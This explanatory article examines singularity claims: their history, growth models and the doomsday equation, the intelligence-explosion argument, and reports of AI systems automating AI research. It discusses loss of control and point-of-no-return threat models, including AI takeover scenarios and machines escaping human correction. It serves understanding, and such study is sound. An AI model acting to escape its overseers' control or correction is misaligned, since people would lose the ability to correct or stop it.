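# The technological singularity, loss of control and the "point of no return": what the arguments claim

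## What the three expressions mean and where they come from

The technological singularity is a supposed point in history at which technological change becomes so fast or so strange that human affairs cannot go on as before. Two other expressions usually appear with it. *Loss of control* is the state in which the people who used to direct a technology can no longer set its goals, see what it does, correct it or stop it. A *point of no return* is the last moment at which somebody could still prevent or reverse an outcome. The main case today is artificial intelligence, especially superintelligence, an AI that would be far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some of the claims, though, are older than computers and apply to technology in general.

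### One warning, several claims

In September 2026, twenty-two researchers and policy specialists published a warning about AI systems that take over the work of AI research. The group included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern machine learning, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that such systems could compress years of progress into months or less. Olson (2026) quoted the paper's bluntest warning in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, an article for the news site Axios: once the intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close."

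That is a hedged point-of-no-return claim, and it depends on other claims, each of which could be true or false independently of the rest. One, about growth, is that on the paper's central estimates, and if no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Another, about control, is that people who do less and less of the research would lose both the opportunities and the expertise to find faults in it. The closing window adds a claim of irreversibility. The paper makes no strong claim of unpredictability. Chan and colleagues call the effects uncertain, but they also make forecasts, including a tentative extrapolation in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

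One of these claims can be true while another is false. Owners can keep control of a technology that grows very fast, or lose control of a slow-growing one over decades. People can also lose control of something and get it back. That is presumably why Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, used two adjectives when he warned the same month of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) brought his words to a wide public.

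Other writers don't separate these ideas. *Entering the singularity*, a 2023 opinion piece in The Hill by J. Mauricio Gaona of McGill University, defines the singularity as the time when humans lose control over their inventions. It calls AI our most unpredictable invention, describes control over its development as "an illusion", and places the "point of no return" at the line between "basic" and "exponential" optimization of learning algorithms. In fewer than a thousand words, it presents growth, unpredictability, lost control and irreversibility as if they were one event, so a reader who doubts one of them can't tell how much of the warning still holds.

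### The word in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally, in the simplest case because it has no value there. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0. It equals 10 at x = 0.1, 100 at x = 0.01 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but it has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined. Between x = 1 and x = 2, the curve is gentle and gives no sign of the singularity. If x is the time left until some date, 1/x grows past every limit as the date approaches, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

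An exponential curve has no such point, because a quantity that doubles every year becomes enormous but is still finite on any date. The "exponential progress" described in much popular writing about the singularity therefore contains no singularity in the mathematical sense.

Physicists use "singularity" for a place where a theory yields infinite values. According to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the curvature of space and time grows without limit towards the centre of a black hole. Most physicists take this as a sign that the theory fails there and that an undiscovered theory describes what really happens. A singularity can also result from the choice of coordinates. In the coordinates that physicists first used for black holes, a term in the equations becomes infinite at the edge of the hole, but a better choice of coordinates removes that infinity.

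This edge is the event horizon, and nothing inside it can escape, not even light. For a black hole as heavy as the Sun, it would lie about three kilometres from the centre. The event horizon is separate from the singularity, and a traveller could cross it in a large enough black hole without feeling anything unusual.

A traveller who crosses the horizon cannot come back, and an observer who stays outside cannot see in, because no signal from the interior ever arrives. Technology writers have borrowed both ideas, often without saying which one they mean. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, meant that there is no way back when he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) that "we are past the event horizon", and he expected the passage to feel "manageable". Others, discussed below, use the phrase for a future that nobody can foresee.

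### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology through an obituary. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who helped found game theory and computer science, died in February 1957. His friend and fellow mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a long tribute for the American Mathematical Society, *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958). In one sentence, Ulam recalls a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which appeared to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue.

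Later writers have often credited the word to von Neumann, but the text does not show that he used it. The sentence is a paraphrase without quotation marks, although the remark just before it, on how human interests may change, has them. Ulam gave no date for the conversation and did not record who said what, so either man may have chosen the word. In the papers of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), the sentence goes back only a few weeks further, to a draft that Ulam posted to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer on 30 December 1957 with an apology for its haste. The sentence does not mention intelligent machines.

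Ulam and von Neumann were both mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term in mathematics. The singularity of 1/x at zero is a *pole*, where the function grows in an orderly way. An *essential* singularity is less orderly. The standard example is e^(1/x) at zero, with x ranging over the complex numbers. In any neighbourhood of zero, however small, the function comes as close as one likes to every complex number, so it has no limit there, not even infinity. Ulam may have meant only "fundamental", but on the next page of the obituary he describes von Neumann's way of forecasting from history as a sort of "analytic continuation", which is the technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. That technique cannot extend a function to an essential singularity. If Ulam intended the connection, the idea of a limit to prediction was already there in 1958.

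A quarter of a century later, Vernor Vinge brought the word into its modern use. Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and won Hugo awards for his science fiction. In the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, he wrote that creating intelligences greater than our own would bring a transition like the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. He took this metaphor from physics, whereas Ulam's probably came from mathematics. The statistician I. J. Good had already argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion".

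The fuller statement is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored in March 1993. Vinge defined the event as "a point where our models must be discarded" and described a runaway "beyond any hope of control". He named several routes to it: computers waking up, large networks waking up together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

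Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence correctly, but then said that von Neumann himself had used the term. He recognized that he was changing its meaning. He thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, whereas he considered superhuman intellect essential and believed that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Early in the new century, hardware would stop improving because people could not automate its increasingly complex design. Machines would be very powerful, but none would "wake up", and the period would look like both a golden age and the end of progress.

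The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a mass readership with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Fortune (2026), the book predicts that AI will reach the human level around 2029 and that humans and computers will essentially merge around 2045. Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. He used the word for a steep but steady climb, with sixteen years between the two events, whereas Vinge used it for a sudden break. Vinge thought that machines cleverer than people would follow soon after machines equal to people, and he discussed what might happen within a month or two, or a day or two, of their arrival.

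### Three schools that share a name

By 2007 the usage of "singularity" was confused, so the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted it out in a short essay, *Three Major Singularity Schools*, published on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog on 30 September (Yudkowsky, 2007). He gave each school a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

Kurzweil is the best-known member of the *Accelerating Change* school. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. Its strong claim is that progress also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive.

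The *Event Horizon* school, which Yudkowsky attributed to Vinge, holds that present-day humans cannot foresee the future beyond a certain point, called the prediction horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that a future shaped by better minds will differ in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict a mind cleverer than their own. On this view, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion in 1997, to know where it would move next.

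The *Intelligence Explosion* school, in which Yudkowsky placed Good and himself, centers on a feedback loop. Intelligence makes technology, and once technology can make greater intelligence, each gain helps to produce the next. The strong claim is that every improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. That threshold matters because if each improvement led to only 0.9 of another, a single first step would yield ten improvements in all and the process would die out. At 1.1, improvements would continue until they reached a physical limit.

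Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to describe the year 2099. If the strong Event Horizon claim is right, the forecast is futile, because no human can predict what superhuman minds will do. If the strong Intelligence Explosion claim is right, the curve is far too slow, because the new minds would do their research at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. These two strong claims also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not say so. Predicting that superhuman minds will rapidly improve themselves up to the limits of physics means predicting what they will do, which is impossible if the strong Event Horizon claim is right.

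Yudkowsky's classification is neater than the views it covers. He credited Vinge with coining the word and with its original meaning, the horizon, but Ulam's sentence is twenty-five years older than Vinge's *Omni* piece, and Vinge's 1993 paper relies on the runaway as much as on the horizon. Yudkowsky's test for a thesis, that it must have premises and a conclusion, holds up well. He used it to dismiss an older definition of the singularity, the moment when technology develops at its fastest, because nothing follows from that definition.

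### Control and return

The claims that people will lose control and that something will be beyond repair are separate from the core claims of the three schools, and have their own history. The novelist Samuel Butler in the 1860s and the mathematician Alan Turing in 1951 both wrote of machines taking control, without using the word "singularity". A claim about loss of control is incomplete until it says who would lose it. A company's engineers may be unable to stop a system that their government could still switch off. The usual answer is "humanity", but humanity as a whole doesn't operate any off switch.

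The phrase "point of no return" comes from aviation, where it marks the place on a flight beyond which an aircraft no longer has enough fuel to return to where it started. That place depends on the aircraft and the wind, and refueling in the air moves it further out. In the AI debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo made this dependence on circumstances explicit in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), which puts the point of no return at the day when people who work to reduce the risks of AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. By that definition, it could come years before any machine takes over.

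The table separates the claims. It lists growth to infinity apart from accelerating change, because an exponential curve satisfies only the latter.

| Claim | What it says | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so each period brings more of it than the last. | On a measure chosen beforehand, progress levels off or slows for good. |
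| Finite-time singularity | Some quantity, such as economic output, follows a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. | Doubling times stop shrinking, or the date passes and the quantity is still finite. |
| Intelligence explosion | Machines that can design better machines start a self-feeding rise in machine intelligence. | Machines do the design work, and progress still keeps its old pace or fades. |
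| Prediction horizon | Present-day humans cannot foresee what happens after some point, usually the arrival of superhuman intelligence. | Forecasts from before that point, specific enough to fail, prove right about what came after it. |
| Loss of control | A named controller can no longer set a system's goals, see what it does, or correct and stop it. | That controller still does all of these things, even when the system resists. |
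| Point of no return | After a certain moment a stated actor, with stated means, can no longer prevent or reverse an outcome. | The same actor, with the same means, prevents or reverses it after that moment. |

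## Growth that would reach infinity on a definite date

The claim of a finite-time singularity is the easiest of these to test because its equation gives a date. The most famous date was Friday, 13 November 2026, when the human population was predicted to become infinite. That day has passed. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the actual population at about 8.3 billion.

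### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Take a population of N people. If each person adds the same amount to it every year, however many others there are, then

dN/dt = aN

where dN/dt is the number added per year and a is a constant. The solution is N = N₀e^(at), which is exponential growth. The doubling time is 0.693/a years and never changes. At 2 percent a year the population doubles about every 35 years.

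Now suppose that people add more per head when there are more of them, so that the growth rate is itself proportional to N:

dN/dt = N²/C, which gives N = C/(t* − t)

Here C is a constant and t* is a fixed date. The growth rate is 1/(t* − t), which is 1 percent a year with a hundred years to go, 10 percent with ten years to go, and 100 percent with one year to go. N doubles each time the remaining time halves. Starting a hundred years before t*, the first doubling takes fifty years, the next twenty-five, and the next twelve and a half. The sum of these intervals never exceeds a hundred years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before t*, whereas exponential growth would need infinite time for them.

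An exponent smaller than 2 can also produce a singularity. If dN/dt = aN^(1+b), any b above zero is enough, while b = 0 gives exponential growth. So the dispute is about whether growth per head rises with size, and whether it keeps rising.

In practice it cannot keep rising forever. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (November 2026) derives the hyperbola from a more general growth equation by assuming that the feedback from population to growth is weak. The paper points out that this assumption fails when the population becomes large, which happens near the singular date. A hyperbola may therefore describe the approach to t* very well but be worthless at t* itself.

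### The doomsday equation

The 2026 date comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), written by three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, led by the physicist Heinz von Foerster. *Doomsday* starts from the usual biological model, in which crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, compete for food, so their numbers level off in an S-shaped logistic curve.

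The paper argued that people may be different because they communicate. They can form coalitions until the whole population plays against nature as if it were a single player, and extra people might then make life safer for everyone. The paper wrote "productivity" (births minus deaths, per head and per year) as a = a₀N^(1/k), which rises with the population N. It offered little argument for this step beyond the growth of cities and mass communication, and relied on the data to test it.

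For data they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ almost to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. A least-squares fit gave

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with an error of 5.5 years either way on the date. The estimates lay within about 7 percent of the curve, as a root-mean-square average. Because the exponent is so close to 1, this is almost the simple hyperbola, and the doubling time is about half the time remaining. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time remaining, but its own general formula gives 0.503.)

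The table sets the curve beside the United Nations' population estimates.

| Year | Curve | UN estimate | Doubling time on the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 34 years |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion | 14 years |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.5 years |

Demographers disliked the paper from the start. One objection was that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy, which the curve requires it to do from about the spring of 2025. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability." Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes the remark from a news report in *Science*.

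Dorn was wrong about that. The real population ran slightly ahead of the curve for more than three decades and fell below it only in the mid-1990s. The historian Alan MacEachern, interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), says the curve started to go wrong around 1993.

The forecast depended on a link between population size and growth rate that began to weaken in the mid-1960s, according to TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026). Population totals respond slowly to such a change because almost everyone alive in a given year was alive the year before. In 2000 the curve was only about 12 percent too high, but the growth rate it implied, 3.7 percent a year, was nearly three times the real one. Anyone who checked the forecast against population totals would have trusted it for decades after its premise had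 stopped being true.

Doubling times are the simplest way to show that population growth stopped following a hyperbola. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) puts the world population at 2 billion in 1926, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. After the 48-year doubling that ended in 1974, the next would have taken 24 years, then 12, then 6, and so on, so the population would have reached infinity in 2022, but it had doubled only once by then.

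After 1960, people had fewer children. Hart says the average fell from five per woman in 1960 to 2.2 now, and annual births fell from 32 to 16 per thousand people. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

That criticism is right about the equation but less fair to the paper, which ends by recommending exactly this. Von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. They calculated that in 1960 it would have to cut the birth rate to about half its level, or families to just above two children. They mentioned legislation and heavy taxes on larger families as possible means, and thought the job would be extraordinarily difficult. The birth rate later did halve,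 mostly without such controls, though China's one-child policy was a very large exception.

Cohen called the exact day of doomsday a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. The paper contains other jokes. Von Foerster and his co-authors wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death." They ran the equation backwards to find "Adam", the moment when N = 1, and got a date 200 billion years ago, about eight times the age of the universe as they understood it. They also observed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years and Napoleon to within 30.

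The anniversary brought a small dispute over what the failure teaches. The economist Javier Birchenall, writing in *Science* in October 2026, called it "a cautionary tale about the dangers of extrapolating from historically exceptional circumstances", as quoted by Slashdot. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, replied that Birchenall had missed the irony. Rocha had discussed the paper with von Foerster, and says its larger point was that complex systems regulate themselves, so extrapolating from their past fails.

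The text supports Rocha on the tone, but only partly on the substance. Von Foerster and colleagues did say that people could control the size of their population. But they also concluded, "with considerable confidence", that technology would feed everyone for at least three more generations because it had done so for the previous hundred. That conclusion is itself an extrapolation, though it has held up so far, and better than the equation has.

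### Why the fitted date moves

Later researchers have refitted the curve with more data and found different dates. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette found that population and economic output both fitted a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years. They did not expect growth to reach infinity either. Population growth had peaked in 1970, about eighty years before the singularity, which they took as a sign that the world had already entered the transition to a new regime.

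The date is uncertain because different dates can fit the data about equally well if the exponent changes too. In a later analysis, the physicist Victor Yakovenko reports that Johansen and Sornette tried singular years of 2030, 2040 and 2050 on the same data and got exponents of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025) notes that the data are too scattered to choose between such values. Von Foerster's error estimate of 5.5 years assumed that the form of the curve was right, which was the most doubtful part.

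Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, also disputes how much of history the hyperbola covers. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2023, Yakovenko found that growth was roughly exponential at first, with a time constant of about 3,000 years, and then gradually accelerated. It became truly hyperbolic only from about 1700, which Yakovenko attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. If so, von Foerster's law describes only about three hundred of the two thousand years it was said to cover.

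In the 21st century, population data no longer follow the hyperbola, and Yakovenko's modified curve replaces the singularity with a population peak around 2030. That date also deserves some suspicion, because the demographic projections that Hart cites put the peak towards the end of the century, at 10.3 billion.

### The law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil bases his argument on technology instead of population. He proposed a "law of accelerating returns" in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and developed it in a 2001 essay. He argues that evolving systems, including technology, change at an exponentially increasing rate because each stage supplies better tools for making the next, and that when one technology nears its limits, another replaces it. In the essay, he concludes that the 21st century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of 2001.

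In Kurzweil's simplest model, the speed of computers depends on what people know about building them, and that knowledge accumulates faster when computers are faster. This gives exponential growth. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially. Both curves are finite on every date, so the singularity he predicted for 2045 is not a mathematical one. He chose that year because he expected the machine intelligence created in it to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing.

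One of Ray Kurzweil's best-known charts, "Countdown to Singularity", shows a different pattern from his law of accelerating returns. It plots major events in the history of life and technology by how long ago each happened and how long the next one took to arrive. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, reanalyzed a version of the chart based on 27 milestones listed by the physicist Theodore Modis, from the origin of the Milky Way ten billion years ago to the internet and the human genome.

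Korotayev borrowed a step from another physicist, Alexander Panov. Dividing one by the number of years until the next milestone turns a waiting time into a rate, in milestones per year. When Korotayev fitted a curve to those rates, he got

rate = 2.054 / (2029 − t)

almost exactly, with the curve accounting for 99.9 percent of the variation. That is a hyperbola, and Kurzweil had been calling it an exponential. Panov's own list of about twenty "biospheric revolutions" gave nearly the same formula, with 1.886 on top and 2027 as the date. The two men had worked without knowing of each other and had not used a single source in common. Add von Foerster's 2026.87, and three different bodies of data point to within about two years of one another.

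This looks like strong evidence for a law of history. Much of it is a product of how people make such lists.

If each milestone on a list is half as old as the one before (8,000 years ago, then 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000), the wait after a milestone of age T is T/2, so the rate is 2/T. This is a hyperbola with its singularity at the present day, whatever the milestones are. Modis's list nearly fits this pattern. From ten billion years ago to five years ago, the ages shrink by an average factor of 2.3 at each step. The formula describes entries that thin out steadily with age, which is also what one would expect if the people choosing them knew the recent past in more detail. One of Modis's milestones covers the Cambrian explosion, the first trees, reptiles, insects and amphibians, while the last hundred years contain three milestones.

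Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made the general objection in 2006 that the line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes always points to "now", whenever the chart is drawn. Someone drawing the chart a century or two earlier, using the milestones that seemed important then, would also have found the singularity just ahead.

To answer the charge that he picked his milestones to fit, Kurzweil plotted fifteen lists of key events from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same pattern in all of them. This answers the suspicion that he chose the events himself, but not Kelly's objection. The compilers are all modern, so they share a vantage point even if they share no sources, and all their lists end at about the present. The same is true of Modis and Panov, whose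 independence greatly impressed Korotayev, although he admits to many complaints about how they chose and dated events.

The near-perfect fit doesn't help establish the date either, because moving the singularity by fifty years changes the fitted rate by only 2 percent for a milestone 2,400 years ago and by almost nothing for older ones. The date depends on the last few milestones, where the compiler of a list has the most discretion. Panov had used a somewhat different method and put the singularity for his own list in 2004.

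Kelly's objection is weaker against von Foerster's equation than against the milestone charts, because the equation is based on population counts, which don't depend on anyone's judgment of what is important. For the same reason, the equation could be shown to be wrong.

Modis draws the opposite conclusion from Kurzweil out of the data they share. Growth in nature, he argues, follows S-curves, and people mistake the lower half of an S-curve for an exponential. The logistic equation shows how easily this happens:

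dN/dt = aN(1 − N/M)

where M is the ceiling. At 1 percent of the ceiling, growth runs at 99 percent of the exponential rate, and no realistic data could tell the two apart. At half the ceiling the curve stops steepening and begins to flatten. Modis places that turning point for the growth of complexity around the year 2000. By this reasoning a good exponential fit cannot show that there is no ceiling, and the fit looks best when the ceiling is far off.

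Kurzweil's law already includes the reply that a new S-curve starts when the old one flattens. There is some precedent in computing, which moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits. But past replacements do not guarantee another, and the law does not explain why one should always arrive in time.

Korotayev did the most to show that the curve is a true hyperbola, but he agrees with Modis that it will not end in a singularity. He takes the singular date as the sign of an inflection, after which the pace of change slows, and he thinks the slowing began decades before that date, in about 1973 for population and world output. Much growth could still follow an inflection, since half of the total growth on a logistic curve comes after the turning point.

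### Economic tests

World output offers a better test than milestones because economists can at least try to measure it. David Roodman, then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, built a statistical model of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, over about twelve thousand years. The model lets growth depend on the size of the economy and adds random shocks, so it produces a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. When fitted to the data, it makes an explosion to infinity "essentially inevitable", with a median year of 2047 (Roodman 2020, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*). A revised version (Roodman 2026) gives the same median year.

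Roodman called the result implausible but still thought the model was worth having. When the model includes natural resources that growth can use up, it no longer reaches infinity, and an explosion can turn into a collapse. He concluded that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run, and that the steady growth of the last century or so may be the exception. This is a much weaker claim than a singularity in 2047, and it is better supported.

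A simple hyperbola reaching infinity in 2047 would require the world economy to grow by nearly 5 percent in 2026 and 10 percent a year by 2037. It has lately grown by about 3 percent a year. Roodman acknowledged in 2020 that his one-variable model poorly reproduces the recent decades of stable growth, among other things.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who had studied premodern growth, doubted the whole approach. He thought economic history was so varied that it would be "very surprising" if one variable, a noise term and a few fixed parameters could capture it. In the discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman replied by defending the "outside view", which means forecasting from the broad historical record without relying on a detailed account of the case at hand.

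The historical record behind this outside view is weak. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so growth in world output was mainly growth in population. Roodman's premodern data are therefore largely the same as von Foerster's, which makes the match between their results weaker confirmation than it seems. TechSpot notes that early population figures are themselves estimates, based partly on assumptions about technology and land use.

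The most influential economic argument in this tradition comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who found in 1993 that larger populations had grown faster over roughly a million years, as one would expect if more people have more ideas and better ideas feed more people. The same article reports that adding UN figures up to 2023 weakens the association. The new observations cover a small part of the timeline, but they include the largest populations ever, which should have grown fastest according to his argument.

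In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus worked out what signs an economy would show if computing were driving it towards explosive growth, then checked whether the real economy showed them. The outcome depends on how easily information technology can substitute for everything else. If it substitutes easily, then as computing gets cheaper it takes over more of production, and overall growth approaches the rapid growth of computing. If it doesn't, the parts of the economy that improve slowly hold back the rest. For example, a company whose software costs nothing still has to pay for buildings, electricity and staff, which make up nearly all its costs.

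Signs of easy substitution would include accelerating productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital owners, and a rising share of information technology within that capital. Nordhaus found that most of his tests for such signs failed. Some indicators, such as capital's share of income, had moved in the predicted direction, but far too slowly for a singularity to be near.

His data stop before the present generation of AI, so the productivity test is worth repeating. In the United States, output per hour worked grew by nearly 3 percent a year between the late 1940s and the early 1970s. Growth then slowed, recovered for about a decade from the mid-1990s, and slowed again. In the mid-2020s it has been between 2 and 3 percent a year, which is faster than in the 2010s but no faster than in the 1950s. Hyperbolic growth would require a rate well above any on record, and still rising.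 Productivity figures lag behind new technology because firms take years to reorganize around it, so they are stronger evidence against a singularity that is already under way than against one that might come later.

The hyperbolic models all depended on a loop in which more people produced more ideas, and more ideas supported more people. The loop broke when societies stopped having more children as they grew richer. AI systems that do research could restore it because money can buy more of them, provided that each round of research still brings in enough to fund the next.

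## The argument for an intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, set out his argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The core of it takes up only a few lines and has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
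2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

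Step 3 holds because Good's definition includes skill at design. This doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine, though Good thought it more likely than not that someone would before the year 2000. The weak step is step 4, because "better" can mean any amount of improvement. Suppose the first machine improves on its makers' best design by 10 percent, the next improves on that by 5 percent, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but the total gain never reaches 22 percent, however long the process continues.

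### Chalmers's version and the missing premise

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the argument more carefully in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine of at least human intelligence, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argued that there will be AI before long, AI+ soon after AI, and AI++ soon after AI+. He took "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so an explosion in his sense could take several decades.

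Chalmers qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create better ones, such as a war, a ban, or a lack of interest. This makes the argument hard to refute, but also less informative. If governments banned the research and no intelligence explosion followed, Chalmers would not have been wrong. He concluded that the main obstacles to a singularity were likely to be a lack of motivation rather than a lack of capacity, which leaves a good deal to human choice.

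To fill the gap in step 4, Chalmers proposed that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent better than the last, intelligence doubles about every seven generations and never stops growing. In support, he argued that the difference between Turing and an average person is small on any cosmic scale, yet Turing helped invent the computer while an average person would have invented nothing important.

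David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, disputed this premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). The comparison with Turing describes one moment in the history of design, when the first ideas in computing were still easy to find, and gives no reason to think that the same proportion holds after hundreds of rounds of improvement. Thorstad thinks it probably doesn't, because researchers in most fields find the easy ideas first.

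### How strong the returns have to be

A simple model turns this dispute into a question about one number. Let A be the amount of research that AI systems can do in a month on a fixed stock of computers, and let Q be all the research done so far. The model assumes that

dQ/dt ∝ A and A ∝ Q^r

The exponent r is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of Q. Doubling A requires Q to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. The AI systems work twice as fast after each doubling, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the last.

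In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First three doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | 3.3 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5 | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17 | 25 years |
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | about 1,000 years |

At r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Like von Foerster's curve, this one cannot continue to infinity, because software must eventually reach physical limits. The model can describe only a temporary burst of progress. At r = 1, growth is exponential. Below 1, the loop continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

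Nobody knows r well. In 2025 Forethought, a research group in Oxford, estimated it at about 1.2, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling would take nearly three times as long as the last if r were 0.4, and about 0.6 times as long if it were 3.6. In 2024 the research institute Epoch AI used the history of several kinds of software to estimate r at about 0.8 for chess engines and more than 1 for some other fields, with wide error margins. All these figures come from periods when people did the research, so they may not hold when machines do it.

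As evidence that ideas get harder to find, Thorstad cites the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, who found that keeping up Moore's law took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. But an 18-fold increase is only about four doublings of research, and the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same period, which makes r roughly 5. For the American economy as a whole, the same economists' figures imply an r of about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but r falls below the threshold only for the economy as a whole.

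Thorstad also points out that exponential increases in computing power have often produced only linear gains. Chess programs, for example, gain a roughly constant number of rating points with each doubling of computing power. But whether the gains count as linear depends on the scale. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in odds. Intelligence has no natural unit to settle which scale is right, which is a reason to measure A by research done rather than by test scores.

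His objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer. AI researchers need chips to run their experiments. Suppose that research depends equally on work and on computing power, and that the supply of chips is fixed. Doubling the work then raises research output by only 41 percent, and r has to exceed 2 for each doubling to take less time than the last. The limit is stricter if some part of the process cannot go faster. By Amdahl's law, if half of a job stays at its old speed, speeding up the other half can at most double the speed of the whole.

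### How much AI research AI already does

The most detailed figures come from *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few percent before February 2025, and that the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, it asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its best model than without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, which Anthropic also thinks is somewhat high.

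Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, includes an index of the company's own automation. By this measure, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, explains that leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. In about 90 percent of the work, Claude did at least large chunks under close human direction.

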